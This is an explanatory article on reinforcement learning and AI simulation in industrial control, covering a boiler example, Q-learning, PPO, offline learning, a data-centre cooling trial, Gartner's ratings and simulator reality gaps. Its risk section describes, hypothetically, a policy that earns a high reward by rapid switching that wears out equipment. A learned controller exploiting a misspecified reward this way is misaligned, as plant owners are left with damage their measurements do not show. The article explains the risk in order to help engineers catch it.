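# How reinforcement learning and AI simulation work in industry, and where they carry safety risk

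## What reinforcement learning and AI simulation are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose actions by trial and error. After each action, or at the end of a task, the training process gives the program a number, called the reward, and adjusts the program so that choices leading to higher total rewards become more likely. AI simulation combines AI and simulation to build AI agents (programs that choose and carry out actions) and the artificial environments where those agents are trained, tested and sometimes run. Companies use one or both to run plants, cool data centres, move robots, set prices, rank content and train language-model agents. They often use the two together because trial and error on a working plant is slow, costly and sometimes dangerous, while a program can fail many times in a simulated plant without hurting anyone.

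### A boiler with a heat store

A hypothetical small factory heats its water with an electric boiler and stores hot water for later in an insulated tank. Electricity costs €40 per megawatt-hour (MWh) at night and €120 in the morning. Once an hour, a controller sets the boiler's power between zero and 4 megawatts.

The state is everything about the plant that affects what happens next: the heat in the tank, the factory's demand, the electricity price and the hour of the day. The action is the boiler's output for the coming hour. The transition is the rule that leads from one state to the next. Here it is mostly arithmetic, since the heat in the tank at the end of the hour equals the heat at the start, plus what the boiler added, minus what the factory drew and what leaked through the walls. But demand varies from day to day, so the same action in the same state can have different results,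 and the transition has to be a set of probabilities. The reward is the negative of the hour's electricity bill, minus a large penalty if the factory runs short of heat. The policy is the rule that maps each state to an action.

This example compares two policies over two hours, ignoring leakage. At 5 a.m. the tank holds 1 MWh, power is cheap and the factory needs 1 MWh. At 6 a.m. power is expensive and the factory needs 3 MWh. One policy follows demand, buying 1 MWh at the low price and 3 MWh at the high one, for rewards of −40 and −360. The other charges the tank early, buying 4 MWh at the low price and then nothing, for rewards of −160 and 0. Both leave 1 MWh in the tank at the end. Following demand costs a quarter as much as charging early in the first hour, but over both hours it costs €400 compared with €160.

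Training tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted. A discount factor of 0.99 per hour multiplies the reward one hour ahead by 0.99, the reward two hours ahead by 0.99², and so on. With this factor, the early charger scores −160 and the demand-follower −396.4. With a discount factor below one third, the demand-follower scores higher, so training would favour it even though it takes no account of the morning.

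The discount factor also determines how much weight slow damage gets. At 0.99 per hour, damage that appears a day later keeps about 79% of its weight, and damage that appears a week later keeps about 18%. Wear that appears after a month keeps less than a thousandth of its weight, unless the engineer penalizes it earlier.

In symbols this is a Markov decision process. Ter, Ajayi and Udekwe (2025), in *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems*, define it by five parts, $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma)$. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions. $\mathcal{P}(s'|s,a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, $\mathcal{R}(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each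 action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all possible random outcomes under the policy $\pi$. For a plant that never stops, $\gamma$ must be below 1, or the sum may grow without limit.

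"Markov" refers to the assumption that, once the current state and action are known, earlier history does not help predict the next state. Whether this holds depends on what the engineer includes in the state. If the boiler's state leaves out the hour of the day, the assumption fails, because demand over the past few hours would then help predict demand in the next hour.

### When sensors show only part of the state

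Sensors in a real plant rarely measure its whole state. Suppose the tank has a single thermometer, at the top. Hot water floats on cold, so the thermometer can read 85 °C whether the tank is full of hot water or has only a thin hot layer over cold water. A policy that uses only this reading has to choose the same action in both cases, even though the factory will soon run out of heat in the second.

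The formal name is a partially observable Markov decision process. It adds a set of possible observations and a function $O(o|s',a)$, the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. Since the true state stays hidden, the best a controller can do is keep a belief $b(s)$, a probability for each possible state, and revise it after every reading:

$$b'(s') \propto O(o|s',a)\sum_{s}\mathcal{P}(s'|s,a)\,b(s)$$

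The sum gives the probability of each state the plant could now be in, based on the probabilities for its previous state. The factor in front then gives more weight to the states that fit the new reading.

Suppose the controller initially assigns a 50% probability to a full tank and 50% to a nearly empty one. The boiler stays off for an hour while the factory draws heat, and the thermometer still reads 85 °C. If a full tank produces that reading 95% of the time and a nearly empty one 10% of the time, the probability that the tank was full at the start rises to about 90%. The history of readings therefore holds information that the latest reading lacks. Exact beliefs usually take too much computation on a large plant, so engineers commonly give the policy a window of recent readings or a neural network with memory instead. Either way, the policy will respond identically to two situations whose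 sensor readings match over the whole window.

### How it differs from supervised learning and conventional control

Most commercial machine learning is supervised, meaning the program learns from examples that come with the right answer. Forecasting tomorrow's heat demand from past weather is supervised because the records include the demand that followed. Choosing the boiler's output is different because the records show what the old controller did and what the electricity cost, but not what would have happened under a different choice. A policy's actions also change the states it meets next, whereas a forecast doesn't affect the weather. Consequences also come late. If the factory is cold at 8 a.m., the cause may be a decision made at 4 a.m., and the training process has to work out which of the decisions up to 8 a.m. caused it. Ter and colleagues list such sparse and delayed rewards among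 the main obstacles to using reinforcement learning on real robots.

Supervised learning can also produce a policy by copying a skilled operator's recorded settings. A policy trained only to copy has no score that would lead it to improve on the operator.

Factories controlled boilers long before any of this. The standard tool is the PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative, which computes its output $u$ from the error $e$, the gap between the temperature the operator wants and the temperature measured:

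$$u = K_p\,e + K_i\int e\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

The first term responds to the present error, the second to accumulated error, and the third to how fast the error is changing. An engineer sets the three constants, which then stay fixed. In the wide sense, this controller is also a policy, one with three adjustable numbers that a person can read. It doesn't take electricity prices into account, so with a fixed target temperature it will buy power even at €120.

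Model predictive control is the closer rival. At each step the controller uses an explicit model of the plant to search for the best sequence of actions over the next $H$ steps. It carries out the first action, takes new measurements and plans again. Ter and colleagues give the textbook form:

$$\min_{u_{0:H}} \sum_{t=0}^{H}\left(x_t^{T}Qx_t + u_t^{T}Ru_t\right)\quad\text{subject to dynamics and constraints}$$

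Here $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ is the control input, and $Q$ and $R$ are the weights on deviations and effort. A boiler operator would replace the squared terms with costs in euros. Given a decent forecast of prices and demand, this controller finds the charge-early plan without any training, and the tank temperature limits are constraints in the problem.

Reinforcement learning does its heavy computation during training, which may take days. The trained policy then needs only a quick calculation for each decision, which helps when the model is too complicated to optimise over in real time. The drawback is that the reasoning behind each decision is hard to inspect, because it is encoded in the weights of a neural network. The policy also stays within a temperature limit only as far as it learned to in training or an outside safeguard enforces the limit.

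Ter and colleagues argue that conventional methods depend on precise models and extensive manual tuning, and that reinforcement learning can do without all or part of the model. The criticism of models applies to model predictive control but less to PID, which engineers routinely tune without one. Reinforcement learning also usually needs a model in practice, because the policy has to learn in a simulator of the plant. According to the same review, most reinforcement-learning algorithms need millions of interactions with their environment to reach even a usable policy, and at one decision an hour, the boiler would take 114 years to complete one million.

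### AI simulation and the digital twin

Gartner, a research and advisory firm, did much to popularize the term AI simulation. It publishes yearly "Hype Cycles", charts that place technologies on a curve from first excitement to routine use. *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* defines AI simulation as the combined use of AI and simulation technologies "to jointly develop AI agents and the simulated environments" where those agents can be trained and tested, and sometimes operate.

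The definition covers both using simulation to improve AI and using AI to improve simulation. Cosmo Tech's *Gartner Highlights Powerful Combination Of AI & Simulation*, a simulation vendor's summary of another Gartner note, calls these simulation-assisted AI and AI-assisted simulation. In simulation-assisted AI, the simulator supplies data missing from real records. A boiler that has never run through a week at −20 °C has no records of one, but a simulator can generate hundreds of such weeks. AI-assisted simulation reduces the computing time a simulator needs. A detailed flow model of the tank might take hours to compute one day, and a neural network trained on its results can replace the slowest parts. The extreme case of AI-assisted simulation is a world model, a simulator learned from data that predicts the results of an action without anyone having written down the physics.

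A digital twin is a simulation of one particular physical asset, kept up to date with data from it. A twin of a factory's tank, for example, takes in the tank's thermometer readings and corrects itself as the insulation ages, while a generic model covers any tank of a certain size. *Emerging Tech*, a Gartner report on simulation vendors (Yin, Black and colleagues, 2025), describes twins from the German firm TWAICE that predict how individual batteries will degrade, and a twin of a car plant at the electric-vehicle maker NIO that is connected to the factory's automated guided vehicles. It also describes the French grid operator RTE's simulator, which projects the life of its equipment more than 30 years ahead. Vendors use the term "digital twin" loosely, and RTE's simulator is closer to a planning model of a whole fleet than to a twin of one machine.

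None of these three accounts mentions a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and a twin can be useful for forecasting alone. Gartner's 2024 document does include an example that combines the two technologies, in which Ericsson demonstrated a system that used reinforcement learning and digital twins to tune the performance of a 5G network. Yin and colleagues report that battery twins lengthen battery life by 15% to 20% and cut unplanned downtime by 25% at best, but they name no study behind these figures.

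### Where Gartner places the two technologies

In June 2024 Gartner estimated that AI simulation had reached 1% to 5% of its target audience. It rated the technology's maturity "emerging" and its benefit "high", and placed it in the Innovation Trigger, the earliest phase of the Hype Cycle. Gartner gives no sample or count for the estimate, so it is best read as meaning that only a few organisations use AI simulation. Gartner also lists four obstacles to adoption. Simulations can only emulate real systems, so a model may perform worse outside the simulator. Pipelines that combine AI and simulation are harder to test, validate and maintain. Many AI practitioners don't know what simulation offers, and few vendors sell the two together.

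Reinforcement learning has no entry of its own on that list, though it is part of several other entries. This is probably an editorial choice. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence 2023* (2023) explained that specific machine-learning techniques belong on a separate list for data science and machine learning.

Gartner keeps several lists, so accounts of what happened next can easily mix them up. *AI Agents Debut Atop Gartner 2025 Hype Cycle for Emerging Tech* (BigDATAwire, 2025) reported that reinforcement learning was on the 2024 list but not the 2025 one. That list covers emerging technologies of every kind and is separate from Gartner's AI list. The removal is also weak evidence of decline, since generative AI dropped off the same list that year even though companies were still using it.

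Little public information is available about either technology on the AI list itself. Gartner's August 2025 announcement (Gartner, 2025) discusses AI agents, data, multimodal models and risk management, but mentions neither reinforcement learning nor AI simulation. Spotlight AR's *Key Findings from the Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025), a secondary summary, puts world models five to ten years from maturity and repeats the hope that they will make AI simulation more feasible. The public page for the 2026 list, dated 1 October (Gartner, 2026), covers control, cost and governance and also mentions neither technology. It reports that 17% of organisations have deployed AI agents, but this figure does not measure use of reinforcement learning, which agents in Gartner's sense need not involve. AI simulation does appear in Gartner's list for banking, and Whatfix's *Gartner Hype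 Cycle for Artificial Intelligence in Banking*, a software vendor's page about that June 2026 report, describes its use in staff training, fraud prevention and testing market scenarios. None of these sources updates the 1% to 5% estimate, which is now more than two years old.

All of this is the opinion of Gartner, an analyst firm that asks readers not to take its publications as statements of fact. *Gartner hype cycle for AI in 2025* (2025), a short item from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, calls the phases "not very scientific" but says they offer some insight. The phases are a fair guide to what vendors and buyers are talking about, but they don't measure how well or how safely a deployed policy works.

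### Where risk enters

The simulator may be wrong. Suppose the boiler's simulator treats the tank as evenly mixed, while the real tank has a hot layer over cold water. The policy learns to rely on heat that the real tank does not have. Gartner puts this gap between simulator and reality first among the obstacles it identifies, and Ter and colleagues warn that even small modelling errors or delays can make a learned policy unstable on real equipment.

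Even with a perfect simulator, the reward may be wrong. The boiler's reward penalizes electricity use and heat shortfalls but not switching, so a policy can earn an excellent return while switching the boiler between zero and full power every hour and wearing out its switchgear within a year.

Testing may be too weak to reveal either fault. If an operator tests the policy in the simulator used to train it, the tank will be evenly mixed, as it was in training. If the operator measures success by the reward, the results will show low bills but leave out the cost of switchgear. A trial on the real boiler in a mild April can catch some of these problems, but it doesn't test the policy in January conditions. Ter and colleagues describe a readiness scale that runs from level 0, for policies evaluated only in simulation, to level 5, for commercial or industrial products. The levels are based on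 where a policy has run, so a level 5 boiler controller could still have a bad reward, which its operator might discover through repair costs.

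## How a policy is trained

Training usually starts with a policy that chooses almost at random and improves it over many rounds. In each round, the policy acts in its environment and the training program records what happens. The program then estimates from the record how good each choice was and adjusts the policy to make better choices more likely. The next round uses the adjusted policy.

Suppose the untrained boiler policy happens to choose 4 megawatts at 5 a.m. The program records the state (1 MWh in the tank, cheap power), the action, the reward of −160 and the next state (4 MWh in the tank, expensive power). The choice looks poor from the reward alone, because the benefit of the stored heat comes only in the next hour. So the program also needs to estimate the return that follows from each state.

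This estimate has two common forms. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. Many algorithms train two neural networks together, an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates their value.

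### Q-learning

Q-learning estimates the value of each action under the best policy, and corrects the estimate after every step:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\right)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state, $b$ any action available there, and $\alpha$ the learning rate, which sets how far one record can move the estimate. Suppose the current estimate for an action is 10. The action brings a reward of −2 and leads to a state whose best action has an estimated value of 15. With a discount factor of 0.9, the action's value based on this record is −2 + 0.9 × 15 = 11.5, which is 1.5 above the old estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the program adds a tenth of that difference to the old estimate and stores 10.15.

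The steps are small because any single record may reflect an unusual day. The value of 15 is also an estimate, so if it is wrong, the update carries part of the error into the earlier state's value.

Once the estimates are good, the policy can choose the action with the highest estimated value. During training it also has to explore by sometimes trying actions that look worse, or it would never discover that it had underrated one. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do this. An ε-greedy policy takes a random action with a small probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise. Other methods favour actions whose values are uncertain, for example by choosing the action with the highest plausible value instead of the highest estimated value.

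For a small problem, the values fit in a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. For larger problems, a deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network. With only one network, each update would also change the values it is learning from, so DQN takes those values from a second copy, which it updates only periodically. DQN still has to find the best action in the next state. That is easy if the boiler has five settings, but a plant with 22 controls and ten settings for each has $10^{22}$ combinations, too many to compare one by one.

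### Proximal policy optimisation

Policy-gradient methods avoid that search by adjusting the probabilities of actions directly. They use the advantage $\hat{A}$, which measures how much higher the return was after an action than the critic predicted for that state. If the critic predicted a return of −300 over two hours and charging early led to −160, the advantage is 140, and training makes charging early more likely in that state.

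A batch of records is expensive to collect, so it is tempting to run many updates on the same batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, report that this often produces "destructively large policy updates". Their method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), removes the incentive for large changes. It compares the new policy with the one that collected the data through the ratio $\rho_t$, the new probability of the recorded action divided by the old one, and then maximises

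$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable weights and "clip" holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Suppose an action has an advantage of 2, the new policy is 1.5 times as likely to choose it, and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. Without the clip, this record would contribute 1.5 × 2 = 3.0. The clip cuts the ratio to 1.2, and the contribution falls to 2.4. Raising the ratio to 1.6 would still give 2.4, so this record gives the optimiser no reason to go further.

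The minimum matters when an update has made a worse-than-average action more likely. If the advantage is −2 and the ratio is again 1.5, the unclipped value is −3.0 and the clipped value is −2.4. The formula takes −3.0, so the full penalty applies and the gradient pushes the ratio back down.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, with a million steps of training and three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 gave an average score of 0.82, while the same method without any limit averaged −0.39, worse than acting at random. Other clip widths averaged 0.70 and 0.76. Ter and colleagues still called PPO a standard baseline for control problems in their 2025 review.

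The clip makes training more stable by discouraging large changes in the policy from one update to the next. It doesn't limit the boiler's temperature or pressure, so over hundreds of small updates, a policy can still arrive at a setting that damages the plant.

### Matching the method to the problem

DQN suits problems with a short list of possible actions, such as which job a machine should do next. PPO handles both lists and continuous settings, such as fan speeds and joint torques. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Optimization in Automation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2025) tabulates the methods researchers have applied to each kind of industrial problem. It lists DQN or other forms of Q-learning under production scheduling, inventory and maintenance planning, and PPO under inventory, electricity demand response, building climate control and robot motion planning. As the overlap shows,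 engineers often have a choice, since they can divide a continuous setting into steps for DQN.

When choosing an algorithm, how hard it is to collect data matters as much as the type of action. Q-learning can reuse old records, even those from a different controller, because its update uses only the state, action, reward and next state. PPO needs records from a policy close to the current one, so it discards each batch after a few rounds of updates. PPO is therefore attractive when a simulator can produce data quickly, but wasteful when each record takes an hour on a real plant.

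Even a small problem can take millions of trials. Suppose a table for the boiler distinguishes 20 levels of stored heat, 24 hours of the day, ten levels of demand and five electricity prices. With five boiler settings, the table has 120,000 entries. At a learning rate of 0.1, each visit to an entry removes a tenth of the remaining error, so removing 90% of it takes 22 visits. At one decision an hour, visiting every entry 22 times would take about 300 years, even if the visits were spread evenly. Basic Q-learning is also slow to learn about delayed consequences. A heat shortage at 8 a.m. first affects the estimate for 7 a.m., and it takes several more passes to affect the estimate for the 4 a.m. decision that caused the shortage.

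Using a neural network reduces the number of visits needed to each state because the network applies what it learns in one state to similar states. For the same reason, correcting the estimate for one state can make the estimates for other states less accurate.

Running simulations in parallel completes the same number of trials much sooner. In PPO, $N$ copies of the policy each collect $T$ steps of data, and the program updates the policy on all $N \times T$ steps together. If an engineer runs 4,000 simulated boilers at once, each needs to cover only 250 hours for a total of a million hours of experience. The copies can also run through different weather and demand, which makes each update less dependent on one unusual day.

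Running more copies of the simulator doesn't correct its mistakes, though. If it wrongly treats a tank as evenly mixed, all 4,000 copies contain the same error.

Gazi and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning has tended to succeed where a policy can practise extensively and the environment changes little afterwards. Their example is a policy, published in 2022, that beat champion human players of the racing game Gran Turismo. Its developers trained it entirely in the game and deployed it there without further learning, so there was no reality gap. A factory boiler doesn't allow such extensive practice, and its conditions change after training.

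### Learning from records alone

Many plants have no good simulator but have years of logs. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on these logs without new trial and error, so training itself can't damage the plant. Offline training is difficult because the logs record only what the old controller did.

Suppose the boiler's operators never used more than 2 megawatts at 5 a.m. The neural network will still produce values for 3 and 4 megawatts by extrapolating from the recorded settings. Say the best recorded setting is worth 10 and both unrecorded settings are really worth 8. If the network estimates the unrecorded settings at 4 and 12, its errors average to zero, but Q-learning takes the maximum, so it picks the setting estimated at 12. The update then passes this inflated value back to 4 a.m. and earlier.

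On a live boiler, the policy would try 4 megawatts, get a worse result than predicted and lower the estimate. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that offline training cannot make this correction. The errors can therefore accumulate and, as *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, drive the policy towards unrecorded actions whose values are overestimated. More training on the same logs doesn't help, because searching for the highest estimated value favours the actions with the largest overestimates.

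Conservative methods lower the estimates for actions that the records don't support. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced the best-known one, usually shortened to CQL. In its general form, training minimises

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\right]$$

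$D$ is the set of records, and $\mu$ samples a broad range of actions, including those the current policy prefers. $y$ is the usual Q-learning target, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and $\alpha$ is now the weight of the penalty. The first term lowers the values of sampled actions, and the second raises the values of recorded actions. The last term keeps the value of each recorded action close to the target computed from its record. No record supports the value of 12 for 4 megawatts, so the penalty can lower it until the policy prefers the recorded setting valued at 10.

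The penalty can also be too strong. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that this approach tends to underestimate values excessively. A policy trained that way stays close to the old controller and keeps its flaws. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a usual range of 1 to 10 for the penalty weight, or an automatic rule that adjusts it during training. The weight is hard to choose well because the logs don't contain the outcomes of untried actions.

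### A live trial in a data centre

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which a policy trained this way controlled cooling equipment in two server rooms of a large commercial data centre in China that hosts a video-sharing website. Each room has 10 or 11 air-cooling units, which use chilled water to cool the air around the servers. Before the trial, PID controllers ran all the units. During the trial, every five minutes, the policy set the fan speed and water valve of each unit it controlled.

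The training data came from about 20 months of logs in Room A (roughly 180,000 records) and 15 months in Room B (roughly 140,000). This is a small dataset for a problem with about 80 state variables and up to 22 controls. Standard research benchmarks often provide a million records for much simpler tasks. The records also lacked variety, because the PID controllers had kept fan speeds and valve settings within a small range.

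Zhan and colleagues made up for this with physics. They first trained a model of heat flow whose structure reflects which sensors and cooling units are close to each other. One part of the model predicts how the room will change over the next step, and another predicts the same change in reverse. The two predictions should cancel out, and if they don't, the model probably has a poor grasp of that situation. The policy then learned to maximise

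$$\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2 - \ell_{\text{sym}}$$

The first term is the estimated value of the policy's action, weighted by $\lambda$. The second penalises distance from the recorded action $a$, and $\ell_{\text{sym}}$ penalises actions for which the forward and reverse predictions are inconsistent. This lets the policy choose actions that differ from the recorded ones where the physical model remains consistent. The reward penalises the cube of fan speed, because a fan's power use grows with the cube of its speed. It also penalises valve opening and high temperatures in the aisles that supply cold air to the servers and in the air leaving the cooling units.

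Before the policy controlled anything, Zhan and colleagues estimated its performance from the logs and inspected its proposed actions. The operator then gave the policy control of four units per room while PID controllers ran the rest, then six, then all of them. In operation, the system filtered out faulty sensor data and averaged each command with the previous four, which prevented sudden jumps.

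The trials ran between January and December 2024 and totaled more than 2,000 hours, or about 83 days. The researchers saw no violation of the 25 °C temperature limit in the cold aisles. The table shows the cooling units' energy use as a percentage of the servers' energy use.

| Controller | Length of run | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | two daytime runs, 6.5 and 7.5 hours | 4.3–4.4% | 6.0% |
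| Policy, 4 units | three daytime runs, 6.5 to 7.5 hours | 3.6–3.7% | 5.2% |
| Policy, 6 units | six days | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Policy, all units | 24 hours (A), 55 hours (B) | 3.4% | 4.9% |

Zhan and colleagues report these results as savings of 14% to 21%. The largest savings, from controlling all units, were measured over one day in Room A and just over two days in Room B. Those runs were in autumn, while the PID runs in the table were in May. Dividing by server energy corrects for how busy the servers were but not for the season or the time of day.

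Other comparisons make the saving more credible. In each room, the percentage fell when the policy took over from PID control, while server load and incoming water temperature stayed stable. In Room B, the policy also ran four units for 14 days from 17 June, followed by 14 days of PID control. The policy used less cooling energy than PID control at every level of server load, and the gap grew as load rose.

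The saving covers only the air-cooling units, not the chillers, pumps and cooling towers that supply them. It comes to about 1 kWh for every 100 kWh the servers use. The policy saved energy partly by slowing the fans and opening the water valves wider, which could have shifted some of the energy use to the chilled-water plant. Zhan and colleagues checked the speed of the water pumps around each handover and found no significant change, but they checked only a couple of days per room.

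The researchers also compared several methods on a small test installation with 22 servers, one cooling unit and a stricter limit of 22 °C. Each method ran for six hours at each of three load levels. CQL saved energy but did poorly at staying within the temperature limit, which the new method never exceeded. "Conservative" in CQL's name refers to its value estimates, so a CQL policy can still let a room get too hot. The researchers compared their policy with model predictive control only on the test installation, so it remains unclear how much of the data centre's energy saving a well-tuned conventional controller could have achieved.

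The evidence comes from a single commercial site, and four of the authors work for Global Data Solutions, which helped fund the study. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the temperature limits were only penalties in the reward, which may not ensure safety under unusual conditions, and they propose training methods that treat limits as constraints. The study shows that a policy trained only on logs can run real cooling equipment for weeks, but it provides much less evidence of how such a policy would handle a heatwave or the failure of several cooling units at once.

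### Learning during live operation

A factory may add a shift, a tank's insulation may age, or an electricity supplier may change its tariff. A fixed policy doesn't adapt to such changes, which is the main argument for letting a policy keep learning while in use. Gazi and colleagues name two conditions that make this learning difficult: few opportunities to interact with the real environment, and changes large enough to require an updated algorithm. They write mainly about systems that deal with people, such as health apps and tutoring software, but the boiler also meets both conditions.

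Exploration has real consequences outside a simulator. If the boiler's policy takes a random action 5% of the time, it does so for 438 hours a year, and one of those hours could leave the boiler off on a freezing morning with an empty tank. Researchers measure the reward lost during learning as regret, which is the expected total reward of the best policy minus that of the learning algorithm over the same period. An operator can't calculate regret in practice, because nobody knows how well the best policy would have done. Gazi and colleagues add that an algorithm with a good guarantee on total regret can still perform very badly early on, when it has little data. Any damage to a plant or harm to a patient may happen during that early period.

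HeartSteps is a phone-based system that sends people suggestions to go for a walk. Too many suggestions lead users to ignore the app or remove it, so the system can't experiment freely. The first version decided at random, with 60–40 odds, whether to send a suggestion, and did not learn from the responses. The researchers used the results to estimate what worked. The second version learned separately for each person, starting from what the first trial had shown. Its designers kept the learning problem simple because a few noisy observations per person could not support a detailed model of long-term effects. They also kept the probability of sending a suggestion away from 0 and 1. This probably reduced the short-term benefit to users, but it gave the researchers better data for designing the next version.

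A policy that keeps learning in operation also changes after it has been approved. Test results apply to the policy as it was when tested, and after a thousand updates the same software may respond differently to the same sensor readings. Clinical trials deal with this by fixing the learning algorithm and its settings in advance, since changing them midway could invalidate the results. Such a trial evaluates a procedure for producing policies, so its average result is weak evidence about the policy that any one patient ends up with.

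The same procedure can also produce different policies on different runs. Gazi and colleagues describe a 2025 result by Guo and Xu about a common learning algorithm that assumes a straight-line relation between circumstances and reward. When the true relation is curved, the algorithm's choices in the same circumstances may never settle and can differ between runs in the same environment. Two identical boilers running the same software could therefore end up with different policies, so a test of one would not cover the other.

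Updates can also erase old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A boiler policy that learns from April to October may lose what it had learned about January. Engineers can mix old records into each update or restrict which parts of the network may change, but stronger protection also slows new learning.

An operator can keep a policy from changing during operation by freezing it, logging its results, retraining it offline and testing the new version before release. The HeartSteps team similarly redesigns its system between deployments, with people deciding which actions, sensors and goals to change. Zhan and colleagues suggest retraining their cooling policy on new logs every few months. Each new version needs its own tests, whatever the law requires. Until it is ready, the plant runs on a policy trained for older conditions.

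## How simulators are built and where they go wrong

A simulator takes a state and an action and computes the next state, along with the sensor readings and reward that the policy receives. Companies build simulators in four main ways: from physical equations, from rules about events and participants, from historical records, and by training a neural network to predict what happens next. All four methods produce errors, and training a policy in the simulator can greatly magnify the effects of small ones.

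### Physics models

An engineer builds a physics model by writing equations for the plant. For the boiler, the inputs are the tank's starting temperature, parameters such as its volume and heat loss, and a series of boiler settings, demands and outdoor temperatures. The program works forward in small time steps and outputs temperatures and energy use.

The equations can leave something out, as when they treat the tank as evenly mixed. Parameters can be wrong from the start or go out of date as the insulation ages. The time steps also add error, because the computer replaces continuous change with jumps. Suppose water in the boiler's heat exchanger warms from 20 °C towards 80 °C according to

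$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{80-T}{10}$$

with time in minutes. After ten minutes the exact answer is 57.9 °C. Euler's method, the simplest way to compute it, multiplies the current rate of change by the length of the step and adds the result to the temperature. One-minute steps give 59.1 °C, and a single ten-minute step gives 80 °C. With 25-minute steps, the temperature jumps to 170 °C, then to −55 °C, and the swings keep growing. Shorter steps or better methods remove most of this error but take more computing time, which adds up when training needs millions of steps.

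### Calibration and Meta's thermal simulator

Calibration means adjusting a simulator's parameters until its output matches measurements. Validation means comparing the output with measurements that were not used for calibration.

Meta built a thermal simulator of its data centres to test control methods, including reinforcement learning. The simulator solves heat-balance equations for a room or a row of servers. Engineers enter the building's geometry, materials and cooling equipment, and reproduce the logic of its existing controls. This approach is a compromise between models fitted to sensor records, which were accurate in normal weather but unreliable in unusual weather, and detailed airflow simulations, which took too long to run.

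Meta validated the simulator on 24 random dates in 2021 by comparing predicted and measured temperatures of the supply air, which enters the server halls. The mean absolute error was 1.3 °F (0.7 °C). Meta also simulated 15 days around a severe winter storm in Texas in February 2021. After setting the starting conditions, engineers gave the simulator only the outside air conditions, server load, and temperature and airflow set points. The error averaged 0.5 °F, with no sign of drift.

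An average error of 1.3 °F could come from errors of 1.0 °F on 23 dates and 8.2 °F on one, and that one date could be the heatwave that the operator cares about most. Supply air temperature is also easy to predict, because the building's controls hold it near a set point. A model that always predicted the set point might have scored well too, and Meta gives no such comparison. The results from the storm are better evidence, because the simulator also reproduced the command that mixes hot and cold air, which ranged from 15% to 100%.

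A cooling policy's reward would depend on temperature, energy use and water use, and Meta was still working on predicting the last two when it published these results. The tests also used the existing control strategy, so they don't show how accurate the simulator would be under a learned policy that ran the equipment differently.

### The dynamics gap and the perception gap

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, divide the reality gap mainly into a dynamics gap, which concerns how the state changes, and a perception gap, which concerns what the sensors report:

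$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{real}}\left[D\left(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot|s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot|s,a)\right)\right]$$

$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \text{real}}\left[D\left(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot|s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot|s)\right)\right]$$

$T$ gives the probabilities of the next state, and $O$ gives the probabilities of the sensor readings. $D$ is any measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A simulator that treats the boiler's tank as evenly mixed contributes to the dynamics gap, and one that ignores a thermometer reading 2 °C low contributes to the perception gap.

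Both formulas average over situations that occur on the real system, and the policy affects which situations occur. Suppose the boiler simulator's estimate of stored heat is off by 0.1 MWh in most hours but by 1 MWh when the tank is nearly empty. The old controller lets the tank run that low in 1% of hours, so the average error is about 0.11 MWh. If a learned policy saves money by keeping the tank nearly empty half the time, the same simulator has an average error of 0.55 MWh, about five times as high.

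Aljalbout and colleagues list many sources of the two gaps in robotics, including these:

| Source | Common simplification | Possible result on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Rigid objects touch at single points | A grasp slips or becomes unstable |
| Friction | A fixed value, often hard to measure | The robot overshoots or stops short |
| Battery | Voltage never drops | Motors deliver too little torque under load |
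| Delay | Motors and messages respond at once | Movements become jerky or unstable |
| Wear | Parts keep their original properties | Performance drifts and vibrations appear |
| Human behaviour | People follow preset patterns | The policy relies on reactions that real people don't have |
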